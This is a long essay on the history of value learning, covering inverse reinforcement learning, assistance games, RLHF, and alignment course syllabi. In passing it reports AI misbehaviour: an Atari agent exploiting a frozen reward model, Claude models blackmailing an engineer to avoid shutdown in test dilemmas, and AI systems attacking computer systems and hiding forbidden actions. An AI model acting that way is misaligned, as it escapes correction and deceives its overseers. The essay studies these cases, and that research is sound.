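Supporters of assistance games also call an accurate human model essential for a machine that shares people's values, as Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell, Dragan and colleagues do in *AssistanceZero* (2025). The machine still needs this model when it asks people what they want, because their answers are also behaviour it has to interpret. An assistance game gives the machine a reason to look for its own mistakes, but the machine can find only those that its model of the person allows for.

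### Learning the mistakes from data

A better model of people could come from psychology or from data. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine studied people who act sensibly on false beliefs about how the world works. Someone who underestimates inertia, for example, will brake too late on an icy road. Their method first uses tasks with known goals to infer the beliefs under which a person's actions would have been close to optimal. It then uses those beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown.

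Knowing the person's goals avoids the impossibility theorem, but one known goal is not enough. With a single task, any behaviour would fit the assumption that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out. Reddy and colleagues add that their algorithm could in principle work without known goals, but in practice this usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn.

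In a simulated navigation task, standard IRL inferred the wrong rewards from users with false beliefs, while IRL that used the learned beliefs inferred the rewards accurately. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect the joint method's poor performance with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

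Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People crashed often, and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It then worked out where each player expected a thrust to take the craft, and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, people landed successfully significantly more often. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that modelling a false belief can make a machine more helpful. The experiment did not test whether the machine could recover an unknown reward function from real people, which Reddy and colleagues tried only in simulation.

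A year later Shah, who had just finished editing *Value Learning*, tested a more general idea. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a person's whole way of planning, including any biases. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann, Christiano, and Steinhardt and Evans, and say they aim to make minimal assumptions instead of none. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows anti-rational planners, so the researchers added one of two further assumptions. Either the machine knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks, or it assumes that the person is close to optimal and starts from a network trained to plan optimally.

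The tests used twelve kinds of simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six kinds chose the best action according to their own way of planning: one planned optimally, two gave the present too much weight, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident and one underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method saw 8,000 demonstrations. The score was the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the most it could have earned. The table averages the results that Shah and colleagues give for each kind of person.

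| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes people are optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Neural planner, assumes people are noisily rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Neural planner, learns biases from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Neural planner, learns biases starting from optimal planning | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumes people are optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |

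On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming either optimality or noisy rationality. Most of the benefit was robustness to noise, since the learned planners did no better than one that assumed optimality when people's behaviour had no noise. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy people who overvalued the present. For them, learning from known rewards scored about 98 or 99 per cent, while assuming noisy rationality scored about 75 to 77 per cent.

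Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic about their method than these averages might suggest. A neural network only approximates planning, and they concluded that the loss from this approximation outweighed the gain from learning the biases. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98 per cent and the learned ones scored about ten points lower. Their conclusion fits the results for the six people without noise better than those for the six with noise, where the exact planner did badly because it didn't account for noise. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done well in both groups.

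Their most instructive result came from removing the assumption that people are nearly optimal. When the network started with neither known rewards nor an optimal planner, its scores fell to about 3 per cent with one training method and below zero with another. A machine acting on these inferred rewards would have done no better than one that ignored the person. The theorem had shown that such failures are possible, and this experiment produced them on an ordinary learning problem. Adding one rough assumption about competence brought the average score back to 86 per cent.

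The paper recommended that, for the foreseeable future, researchers take a middle course between learning everything from data and writing in human biases by hand. Later work on assistance games took much the same approach.

### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

The case for continuing depends on what happens with an imperfect model of human error, since nobody expects a perfect one. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with about eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They gave a machine the correct model of each bias and measured how well it inferred the person's rewards. In 20 small random environments, every bias except an uneven response to gains and losses had at least one setting that made people's rewards easier to infer than those of perfectly rational people.

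Their driving example shows how this can happen. A driver has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars in all four cases, so watching her reveals almost nothing about which reward function she has. A short-sighted driver also merges if she cares little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. Seeing her choice narrows the four possibilities to about two.

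This helps only if the machine's model of the person includes the short-sightedness. When the machine wrongly treated biased people as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a person who looks four steps ahead may walk to a small nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off. A machine that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes the small one about as much as the large one. Encouragingly, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually still worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues note that benefiting from a bias still takes a precise model of it.

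In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a general rule and proved one result favourable to value learning and one unfavourable. The unfavourable result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observations and any assumed model of a person, the person's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead the machine to infer a badly wrong reward function. The proof makes the person's behaviour differ from the model at exactly the actions the machine observed, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

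The favourable result requires behaviour to change smoothly and consistently as the reward changes. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the assumed model's predictions are from the person's real choices, and c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. A more accurate model therefore guarantees a tighter bound, but because the error is squared, reducing D to a quarter only halves the bound on the typical error. If c is 2, a D of 0.04 allows a typical error of up to 0.2, and a D of 0.01 allows up to 0.1.

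The guarantee can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues give a limit on D when the machine is wrong about how strongly someone discounts the future. Suppose there are five possible actions, no single reward exceeds 1, and the person multiplies the value of each later step by 0.99 while the machine assumes 0.98. The formula then allows D to be as large as 500, which is too high a limit to be useful. Their experiments were more reassuring. They collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, trained a program to imitate them, and moved the machine's model in stages from near-perfect play to the imitation. The machine's estimate of the landing site improved steadily. But the site was a single number and the experimenters knew in which direction to improve the model, advantages that researchers studying people's values would not have.

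Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate were much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank possible policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that if the machine uses even a slightly wrong discount rate, or a slightly wrong description of how actions affect the world, no standard model of behaviour can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

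For example, someone who values tomorrow at 0.99 of today is indifferent to paying £990 now for £1,000 tomorrow, so her behaviour cannot reveal whether her reward function contains that trade. If she valued tomorrow at 0.98 of today, the same trade would be a loss of £10. With sums a million times larger, the loss would be £10 million, which could outweigh everything else she wants. Two reward functions that are indistinguishable at one discount rate can therefore differ greatly at a slightly different one.

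The two papers agree on the mathematics but make different assumptions about reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with enormous hidden trades that no person is likely to have. They acknowledge that excluding these might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward function isn't excluded too. They also note that some errors are harmless. A machine still ranks policies correctly if it misjudges how noisy people's choices are, as in the cake example with any positive β.

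Other theorists worked out when behaviour does determine a reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that a machine can typically recover rewards by observing the behaviour they produce in two suitably different settings, which can be two discount rates or two environments where actions have different effects. The machine cannot identify a constant added to all the rewards, but that constant does not affect any choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for recovering rewards this way. These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because they assume that people are noisily optimal and that the machine knows each environment and discount rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes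 that researchers cannot realistically eliminate ambiguity about rewards or errors in models of behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

By 2025 assistance games were still a minor approach. Laidlaw and colleagues write that researchers had largely dismissed them for complex tasks because planning under uncertainty about the goal seemed to need too much computation, and because the method needs a model that predicts how people respond to the machine. Only the second reason resembles the objections in *Value Learning*.

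They built a test in the video game Minecraft, in which an assistant has to help a person build a house from a plan it cannot see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, since most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. In their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search based on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses those predictions to choose an action. With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 27 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

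The simulated builder had to resemble real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several ways of making one, using recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. After three minutes, the real people had finished about 25 per cent of a house. A builder trained only to earn reward had finished 79 per cent, and one trained only to imitate the recordings had finished 9 per cent because its small errors accumulated. The best model combined imitation with planning towards the goal and finished 26 per cent. Shah and colleagues had recommended this middle course of assuming that people pursue their goals fairly sensibly and learning the rest from data.

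Real players rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with the resulting assistant than when they built alone. It also learned from corrections, so if it built a wall too high and the player removed a block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. The study did not compare the assistant with full RLHF, which is hard to apply when people would have to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The results show that assistance games can work on a fairly large problem, but not that they work better than the method most companies use.

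Laidlaw and colleagues suggested treating a conversation with a chatbot as an assistance game. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, REVOIR, that does something close to this without further training. A language model lists possible meanings of a request and estimates how likely each one is. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and, as in the commuter example, asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble.

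In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less and relied on the corrections. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions when given more time to think. However, language models played all the users, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list tests with real people as an important next step.

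Other limits would remain however accurate the model of people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which a person and an assistant can learn, over many rounds, to earn nearly 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

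### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

IRL also continued, often with a different purpose. *IR³* (2026) uses it to find out what a language model learned from RLHF. The method compares the model's answers before and after training, and assumes that training multiplied the probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward. If one answer became four times as likely and another stayed the same, the first must have a reward higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers can then look for signs that the model is exploiting flaws in its reward. Because they know a good deal about the model's training, they can justify their assumptions about how rewards shape its behaviour far more easily than they could for a person. Even so, *IR³* acknowledges that several reward functions could produce the same behaviour.

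In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a reward function, as code, that explains an expert's demonstrations. People can read and check the code, which addresses the worry that a learned reward function might be wrong in ways nobody notices. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, simple instruction-following tasks and phone apps. A 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, covers work of this general kind. All of this work is either narrow value learning or a tool for inspecting models, and none of it is meant to recover everything a person cares about.

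### What would change people's minds

Supporters and critics agree that a machine needs assumptions about people, so evidence about how many it needs should affect both sides' views. Shah and colleagues made considerable progress in small mazes with two assumptions, that people plan consistently and that they are fairly competent. If similarly short lists kept working as tasks became more like ordinary life, critics would have less reason to think that writing down the assumptions amounts to writing down human values by hand. If each new domain needed its own long list of exceptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's examples of anchoring suggest, supporters would have reason to give up ambitious value learning and keep the narrow version.

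The size of the harm from small errors matters just as much. Someone who expects the smooth behaviour that Hong and colleagues assume will see every advance in psychology or machine learning as progress towards alignment, but should worry if models that predict people better turn out no better at identifying what people want. Someone persuaded by Skalse and Abate would want a realistic restriction on reward functions that excludes the huge hidden trades but still includes the rewards people actually have.

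Experiments can't easily provide this evidence. Researchers need to know the true reward function to score an inferred one, and Chan and colleagues give this as a reason for simulating people instead of recruiting them. The experiments that did use real people assigned them a goal, such as a landing site or the plan of a house. Researchers can't assign the commuter the life she wants, so they have no known answer against which to check the machine's inference.

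## The case that human feedback and language models displaced inverse reinforcement learning

While these researchers worked on better models of human error, AI companies were training language models on people's ratings. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), worked, and kept working as models grew. A third explanation for the decline of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that RLHF displaced it for these practical reasons, and that people added the philosophical objection afterwards.

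### What the dates show

Researchers had scaled RLHF up to deep neural networks before Shah collected the essays. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) built a research agenda around the same approach, which it called reward modelling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

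| Date | What appeared |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | The experiments with video clips by Christiano and colleagues |
| October 2017 | Armstrong's essay, in its first version |
| November 2018 | The six essays in the first part of *Value Learning* |
| November 2018 | The reward modelling agenda of Leike and colleagues |
| February 2019 | The conclusion of *Value Learning* |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues |

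*Value Learning* can't have led to experiments that came out more than a year before it, but some of its arguments were older and might have. Christiano wrote one of the reposted essays and was the first author of the 2017 paper, so he may have turned to comparisons partly because he doubted that anyone could model human error well enough. The dates allow this, although the paper's introduction gives practical reasons for the choice.

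Leike and colleagues were already using the objection in 2018, more than three years before InstructGPT, while they were building the alternative to IRL. This makes it unlikely that people added the objection afterwards. They list two shortcomings of IRL. The first is the objection itself, that behaviour alone does not determine a reward function, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality. The second is that acting out a wish is an inefficient way to communicate it. Asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it yourself at eight for several days while a machine watches.

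InstructGPT can explain why researchers who wanted to align language models had little reason to return to IRL, but it came out in 2022, too late to explain any earlier loss of interest.

### Why comparisons were more practical

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. IRL needs demonstrations, and it is hard to steer a simulated robot through a backflip when it has many joints and a non-human body. But people can tell whether the robot has done a backflip, and it learned to do one from about an hour of their feedback.

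Another reason was that the method took little human time. These programs needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could score. Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to predict people's preferences, and asked people about less than 1 per cent of what the program did. The clips lasted one or two seconds and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair, so the 700 comparisons for a typical robot task took 35 to 58 minutes. The contractors who made the comparisons were not experts and had read only a sentence or two about the task. A survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), also credits the approach with drastically reducing human effort.

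Comparisons also suited large networks, which could learn from them by ordinary supervised learning. The method adds up the rewards that the second network predicts for each of two clips, then applies the usual noisy-choice formula to the totals. If the totals are 2 and 1, the person should prefer the first clip with a probability of about 0.73. Training adjusts the network until such predictions match people's answers. The calculation is simpler than in IRL because it involves no planning. To find how likely an action is under some reward function, an IRL algorithm has to work out what the person would expect to follow from that action and from the alternatives. Shah's maze experiments show that networks lose accuracy when they approximate this planning.

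Leike and colleagues add that keeping the reward model separate from the agent lets researchers replace the agent with a more capable one as the technology improves. They also assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, a machine trained on people's judgements can do better than the people who trained it. This avoids part of the difficulty in Christiano's essay, because the machine can plan a better journey without finding the mistakes in the commuter's own journeys, provided that she can recognise a better one when she sees it.

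Shah, by then a research scientist at DeepMind, described the same trend on the podcast TalkRL in about 2022. IRL usually assumes full demonstrations of a task, often by a person operating a robot remotely, while deep learning was moving towards having people evaluate particular things a system does. Shah still thought that AI systems should reason as they would in an assistance game, but he planned no more technical research on the mathematics of these games. He noted that finding the optimal behaviour takes an impractical amount of computation.

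Researchers kept using demonstrations, and methods related to IRL were still competitive where people could show a machine what to do. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model to imitate good answers before they used rankings. Shah helped organise a Minecraft competition in which teams could use any kind of human feedback to train agents for tasks such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it. The winners combined a lot of hand engineering with more than 80,000 labelled images. The runners-up used inverse Q-learning, a relative of IRL, and Shah considered the two results comparable.

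How far RLHF replaced IRL also depends on what counts as IRL. The 2019 survey describes learning from preferences as trying to find a person's hidden reward function, as IRL does, but from different evidence. Leike and colleagues classify IRL as a form of reward modelling in which the feedback is behaviour. Christiano and colleagues say their method could be seen as a special case of the assistance game, in which the human can only state preferences. On this reading, researchers kept the idea of inferring a reward function from people but mostly stopped inferring it from demonstrations.

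### Ratings are behaviour too

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to ratings as well as other behaviour, so anyone who gave up IRL because of it should have had the same doubts about RLHF. A rater who consistently preferred the worse of two clips would train a program to do the task badly.

Christiano and colleagues did model human error. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters occasionally slip even when one clip is far better. This lowers the probability in the example above from 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps the probability that a rater picks the better clip at 0.95. The assumption accounts for careless mistakes but not consistent ones. If raters like confidence and can't tell a confident wrong answer from a correct one, the reward model will learn to favour confidence, and more ratings will reinforce this. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for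 learning from preferences, uses the same formula and acknowledges that unknown biases in the rater could lead to poor inferences.

The usual reply is that RLHF never aimed to learn a complete utility function. Leike and colleagues say they are trying only to let one user communicate what that user wants for the task at hand, not to learn a person's "entire preference payload". They assume a machine can learn this accurately enough, since most people manage to work out each other's intentions. They want a machine that people can trust more than current systems, and don't consider complete trust necessary.

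This is a good defence of RLHF, but it works equally well for narrow uses of IRL, such as planning the commuter's route. Both methods can work with rough assumptions about the person when the goal is a particular task, and the theorem applies to both when the goal is to learn everything a person values. Either way, the theorem gives no reason to replace one method with the other, so it can't by itself explain why RLHF succeeded where IRL did not.

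A weaker form of the objection does favour RLHF, because people may make fewer consistent mistakes when they judge than when they act. The Lunar Lander players who kept crashing could presumably tell a crash from a landing, so a machine that assumed they were noisily rational would have learned more from their ratings than from their flying. Someone persuaded by Steinhardt and Evans's warnings about wrong models could reasonably have preferred comparisons for this reason.

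That advantage shrinks when results are hard to judge. Leike and colleagues cite machine code, a company's computer network and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take time to appear. They suggest training AI assistants on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones. For instance, an assistant might summarise a novel's plot for someone who has to rate the novel. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate.

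They also reproduce an experiment that shows what can happen when a program optimises a learned reward without further correction. The researchers trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent to maximise its predictions. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting new comparisons throughout training helps prevent this. RLHF in that form depends on people continuing to correct the machine, which ambitious value learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

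### Did language models make the worry obsolete?

By 2023 language models could answer many moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Some people concluded that earlier writers had been wrong to think specifying human values would be hard. The dispute centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, expected alignment to be extremely difficult.

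Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a narrower claim than many readers thought. He agreed that MIRI had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and had always seen making the AI care about them as an extra difficulty. But he distinguished both from the problem MIRI called value identification, which requires a function that programmers can consult to find out how good any outcome is. An AI that understood human values privately would not provide this, since it might lie or stay silent.

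Barnett's main example is Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". In the essay, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wish left out nearly everything the person cared about. Barnett argued that GPT-4 would not make this kind of mistake, and that anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He concluded that value identification was turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI's writers should become somewhat more optimistic about alignment as a whole.

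In a passage that Barnett quotes, Soares gives a different account of the history. As he remembers it, people assumed that an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what it needed to know about their values, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Soares had also written that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at any chosen goal at all. Bensinger conceded a different point, that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

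The old documents support parts of both accounts. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda warned that a machine clever enough to work out what its makers intended might still not pursue it, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. This supports Soares, but the same passage also calls it implausible that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. In a talk from the same year, Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the optimiser to the result correctly. These statements support Barnett's claim that MIRI worried about both problems.

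His argument also bears on the *Value Learning* essays, although he was not writing about IRL. People write down many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said a machine would need, and language models learn from that writing. If the commuter misses the 8:05 because she is reading the news, a language model can suggest that she probably meant to catch it, and that someone could ask her. The theorem still holds, because text is also behaviour and someone has to assume that it means roughly what it seems to mean. But Christiano's doubts that anyone could ever produce a good enough account of human error now look less justified, at least for everyday situations.

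Ambitious value learning needs more than everyday judgement, because a powerful AI would search for whatever outcome scores highest. The Atari experiment suggests that such a search can find where a reasonable-looking function is wrong. Barnett expected the demand for a standard above human judgement and called it unreasonable, partly because the failures in MIRI's own stories were failures of common sense. This is a fair reading of the stories, but it doesn't answer the concern about optimisation, since a function can be right about burning buildings and still be wrong about some strange outcome that nobody has considered.

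A year later Barnett wrote that he had expressed himself carelessly, and restated his main point as a claim about behaviour: language models generally carry out instructions as people mean them, and do not pursue a literal reading to a disastrous extreme. One reviewer called the essay extremely important but complained that the discussion had made essentially no progress. Part of the difficulty is that good behaviour fits both sides' accounts. A model that cares about people and a model that has only learned which answers they like may act identically in every test, much as a planner that maximises a reward and one that minimises its negative do in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

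### Training models on written values

Later work has tried to make models act on values that people have written down. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned to him, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared how several kinds of extra training affected behaviour in fictional dilemmas where some of Anthropic's Claude models had misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three such dilemmas and the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

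| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas and explaining the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of the right action helped only a little, although they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice in the last row followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of behaviour. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution together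 with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for signs that a model had memorised the constitution without adopting it. Models that remembered more of its contents tended to blackmail less, which suggests that knowledge and behaviour were connected. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. This difference gives some support to MIRI's distinction between knowing values and holding them. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

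Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found something close to Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity in practice. They trained models on documents about a written specification of how the model should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if their specifications differed. The examples of good behaviour were compatible with more than one set of values, and the specification influenced which one the model learned.

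It is still uncertain how far such training extends to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He also expected such problems to become harder to detect from what models write, because newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. His team therefore examines activity inside the network as well as what models write.

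## What the introductory courses assigned, version by version

AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on alignment, also began in Cambridge, where Garriga Alonso's reading group took up the first part of *Value Learning* in 2019. The course brought some of the same essays to far more people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can.) It started with a conversation in November 2020 about the city's AI safety discussion group, whose members read a paper or blog post and then met to discuss it. Some knew a lot, others had no background, and keen newcomers tended not to come back. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, offered to compile a structured curriculum. EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran the first rounds, and BlueDot Impact, a non-profit which grew out of EA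 Cambridge, later took over.

Participants met in small groups for an hour and a half each week, after about two hours of preparation. Ngo asked everyone to do the core readings and left the further readings optional. He took nearly all the readings from existing work, partly because he had no time to write many new ones. Someone who wrote a post-mortem on RAISE, an earlier and unsuccessful attempt at an AI safety course, thought this choice explained why Ngo's course did better, since RAISE had tried to create its own material. Relying on existing work also meant that essays written for researchers could become homework for beginners, and that Ngo could only cover a topic well if somebody had already written something good about it.

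The table shows the course's material on learning from people, version by version. No copy of the original early 2021 syllabus or the summer 2021 revision has been found.

| Version | Core or main readings | Relevant optional readings |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 (from an adaptation) | Imitation learning, learning from human preferences, a summary of assistance games | *Occam's razor is insufficient…*, *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, the 2016 CIRL paper |
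| Summer 2021 | No copy found | No copy found |
| Early 2022 | Imitation learning, learning from human preferences, IRL | No copy of the full list found |
| Late 2022 | Imitation learning, RLHF, AI-written critiques, automated red-teaming, Christiano's essay on goal inference | Armstrong's essay, the 2016 CIRL paper |
| 2023 | RLHF, an example of IRL, Christiano's essay on goal inference | *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* |
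| 2024 | General introductions to alignment, then a unit on RLHF | Christiano's essay on goal inference |
| 2025 (a new course) | RLHF, Constitutional AI, filtering of training data | No copy found |

### Assistance games as a live proposal in 2021

The earliest syllabus survives in *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an adaptation that its compiler credits entirely to EA Cambridge. The list includes a podcast episode from 17 February 2021, so it was finished no earlier than the second half of the first round, which ran from January to March. The original had seven weekly discussions and the adaptation has eight, apparently because someone split the week on threat models in two. Some optional readings appear in both halves. The other weeks may follow Ngo's list exactly, but this copy isn't enough to confirm that.

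In the week on learning from humans, everyone read about imitation learning (in which a machine copies what people do), learning from human preferences, and assistance games. The adaptation describes these as the building blocks for solving outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right objective. The reading on assistance games summarized, in under 1,500 words, the research agenda of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah had edited *Value Learning*.

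There were six optional readings. Three presented assistance games or the thinking behind them: the 2016 CIRL paper, a paper on the benefits of assistance over reward learning, and a newsletter's summary of Russell's *Human Compatible*. Another proposed a single framework for different kinds of reward learning. The other two were Christiano's essay on ambitious and narrow value learning and the *Occam's razor* paper by Armstrong and Mindermann. Christiano's essay on goal inference was not on the list.

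That spring, the course taught beginners that assistance games were one of the main approaches to alignment, and it listed the impossibility theorem only as an optional reading. It did not teach that IRL had failed, whatever researchers thought of it by then.

Ngo revised the curriculum heavily for the summer 2021 round. Participants mostly liked the readings, but a few found them very philosophical or abstract and wanted more about current machine learning. Later versions moved in that direction.

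### IRL as a core topic in early 2022

For the round that started in January 2022, Ngo made IRL a core topic. He described behavioural cloning (a simple form of imitation learning), reward modelling and IRL, with CIRL as a notable variant of IRL. He wrote that each improved on standard reinforcement learning in some ways but had weaknesses that kept it from solving the whole alignment problem. He assigned different IRL readings to people who knew the method and people who did not. His introduction to the week discussed neither Christiano's essay on goal inference nor Armstrong's.

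Ngo stated his reservations about IRL in a note for participants, which presented the week's techniques as a trade-off between power and alignment. Behavioural cloning gives a machine the fewest incentives to misbehave but is the hardest to improve beyond human ability. Reward modelling can reward a machine for good behaviour that nobody expected, but also for misleading the people who judge it. IRL might work even on tasks that people cannot evaluate, an advantage over reward modelling, but Ngo thought it depended too much on assumptions about people.

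Ngo reworded his point about IRL's assumptions at least twice. At first he wrote that IRL "relies most heavily on assumptions about human rationality". After a reader complained that the note used "deception" ambiguously, he rewrote the note and called the assumptions "implausibly strong". In the late-2022 version, he wrote that the theoretical case for using IRL or CIRL on tasks people can't evaluate relies on "implausibly accurate models of human (ir)rationality".

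The first two wordings could suggest that IRL works only if people are rational, but Reddy and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues, had already built versions for people who are not. The last wording is more accurate because it identifies the difficulty as describing people's errors well enough, as Christiano, and Steinhardt and Evans, had done. It also limits the criticism to tasks that people can't judge, so it doesn't imply that IRL would fail at tasks like planning the commuter's trip to work.

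In the same online discussion, Ngo was blunter about assistance games. He thought they were far less promising than Russell made them out to be, and that CIRL accounts for less than 5 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent, of the conceptual work of solving alignment. Another commenter compared CIRL to the rocket equation: someone who discovers it has good reason to be excited, even though nearly all the work of reaching the Moon remains. This commenter gave about even odds that Ngo's objection would doom a serious attempt at assistance games, but thought people should obviously pursue the approach if there were no other objections.

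A third commenter argued that almost all of the difficulty is in the rule the machine uses to update its beliefs about what people want, and that CIRL reduces this rule to one small component, which researchers then ignore. In the commuter example, the rule is the formula for how likely she is to take the train if she values a minute at 20 pence or at 10.

Ngo chose the readings and had a low opinion of CIRL. Within a year he had moved it out of the core of the course, though he never gave his opinion of it as a reason for changing the reading list.

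### The objection without the method

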